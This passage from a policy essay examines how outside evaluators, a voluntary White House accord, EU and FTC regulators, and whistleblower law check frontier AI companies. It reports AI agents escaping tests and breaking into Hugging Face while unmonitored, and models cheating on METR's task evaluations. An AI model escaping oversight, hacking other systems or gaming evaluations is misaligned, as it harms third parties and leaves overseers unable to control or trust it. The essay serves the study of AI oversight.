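| Auditors due under the White House accord | Not yet clear | Not yet clear | The accord is voluntary |
| European Commission | Models, which it can evaluate itself | Possibly internal research, if the law exempts it | Fines and limits on market access |
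| US Federal Trade Commission | Documents and sworn testimony | What nobody wrote down or will admit | Can seek orders against unfair or deceptive practices |
| Employees | Daily work and pressure from managers | Decisions made above them | None, but they can alert someone who has it |

### Evaluators and the terms of their access

OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave it the model's unedited reasoning, answers to a questionnaire, and a version of the model without the usual safeguards. Despite this extensive access, the results were hard to interpret. METR estimated the length of software task that the model could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

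METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve its report. Both sides understood informally that the review was meant to protect secrets, and METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

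The same report shows what an invited evaluator can miss. METR cited OpenAI's extensive monitoring of models in internal use as reassuring. About two weeks later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during tests that the monitors did not cover. METR's statement wasn't wrong, because it described internal use rather than these tests. But an evaluator who depends on what the company shares may never hear a warning like the one two employees reportedly gave executives about monitoring during tests.

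METR has also carried out two broader exercises, one from February to March 2026 and another from August to October, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. The second included METR's study of Anthropic's internal data, and Anthropic again controlled the redactions.

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman then promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as participants in a pilot.

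The terms are narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to examine OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the participating staff and decides on any request for more access. OpenAI can also ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

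Some of the terms protect Transluce's independence. OpenAI isn't paying Transluce, although it covers the computing costs. Transluce can publish which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which six people will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine oversight. Apollo may also publicly explain the limits it worked under.

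Even an unpaid evaluator depends on the company for access. Transluce hopes to return for a fuller assessment in early 2027, on terms the two sides have not finalized. An evaluator who wants to be invited back has some of the same reasons to be lenient as an auditor in Gujarat who wanted to be rehired. Publishing refusals makes it harder for OpenAI to limit access quietly, but it doesn't remove that dependence.

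Restrictions on talking to staff may matter most for detecting pressure from executives. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Such an employee could not privately tell the team that a manager had cut a test short. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

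OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees. A company also has legitimate reasons to limit who can read its internal messages, which may contain trade secrets or legal advice. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, called Altman's September statement "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to back away from quietly. Mowshowitz agreed that the pilot fell short of the promise but welcomed it because nobody had forced OpenAI to run it.

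### The White House accord

According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presented the pilot as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. AI companies signed the voluntary accord with President Trump on September 29, 2026. On December 3, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

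Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, so the companies are to hire their auditors a month before they know what the standards require. If each company also chooses and pays its own auditor, the arrangement will resemble the one that failed in Gujarat. The accord could reduce the risk of a similar failure by having someone else assign the auditors or a second team repeat some of their work without notice.

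### What regulators can demand

European regulators have stronger powers. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their providers. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, that would be $300 million, 300 times SB 53's maximum for one violation.

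According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents escaped from tests and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue a research exemption puts such tests outside the law. If they are right, the Commission could inspect a model on sale but not the internal work in which the July attack began.

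In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the investigation could be costly and force it to change how it designs its models.

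The FTC, unlike an invited evaluator, can question an executive under oath about who decided to continue a test. But its case would have to concern unfair or deceptive practices, and an executive who pushed staff to hurry might not have deceived anyone.

### Employees who report problems

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined all reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 to see who had exposed them. They found that detection did not rely on investors, auditors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main regulator of financial markets. In a 2007 draft, Dyck and colleagues gave these shares:

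| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 19% |
| Industry regulators | 16% |
| Auditors | 14% |
| News media | 14% |
| SEC | 6% |

Employees exposed more frauds than any other group, but still fewer than one in five. The figures cover only discovered frauds, so they don't show how many employees knew of a fraud and kept quiet. The share of cases found by people whose job was to look for fraud rose from 35% before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the rules for companies and their auditors, to slightly more than half afterward.

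Money also affected who came forward. Whistleblowers who report fraud against the US government can receive part of the money it recovers, and Dyck and colleagues found that this incentive influenced detection without producing more frivolous lawsuits. SB 53 offers no such reward.

The California law does protect some employees from retaliation. Senate Bill No. 53 covers staff who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to:

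- the state attorney general
- a federal authority
- a manager with authority over them
- a colleague who also works on these risks and has the authority to investigate or correct the problem

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported a problem, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. Starting in 2027, the attorney general must publish a yearly summary of the reports the office receives.

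This protection has large gaps. An engineer on a product team who notices that colleagues skipped a safety test may not count as a covered employee. The list of recipients leaves out journalists and outside evaluators, so the law wouldn't clearly protect a researcher fired for what they told METR. An employee may also struggle to show that a shortened test created a catastrophic risk. Showing that the company broke a promise in its framework could be enough, though, because SB 53 makes following the framework a legal duty.

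### Attitudes and their effects

Most of these checks detect only the effects of an executive's attitude. A model evaluation measures what a model can do. A random inspection could show that staff skipped a test, but they might have skipped it because an executive was impatient, because they misunderstood the rule, or because the company had too few testers.

Investigators need records of what an executive said, or people who dealt with the executive, to find out what the executive wanted. Staff interviews provided such evidence at Boeing, and court-ordered disclosure provided some at Meta. Sworn testimony to the FTC could also provide it, but executives can say they always supported safety, and investigators would need documents or other witnesses to contradict them. Embedded assessors might notice pressure from above if they could speak freely with staff and read internal messages, but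 OpenAI's pilot restricts their conversations with staff and doesn't let them read internal messages.

Surprise checks can provide indirect evidence. If a company works carefully only when it expects an inspection, somebody there is treating the rule as just for appearances. The inspector would still have to find out whether that attitude came from the chief executive or a team lead.

A regulator can sometimes improve practice without knowing what managers think. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked, and did nothing to persuade plant managers that pollution mattered. About six months after the last audits, the plants under the new system were still polluting less than the others. The study ended there, so it doesn't show whether the improvement would have lasted if the managers had stopped expecting accurate audits.
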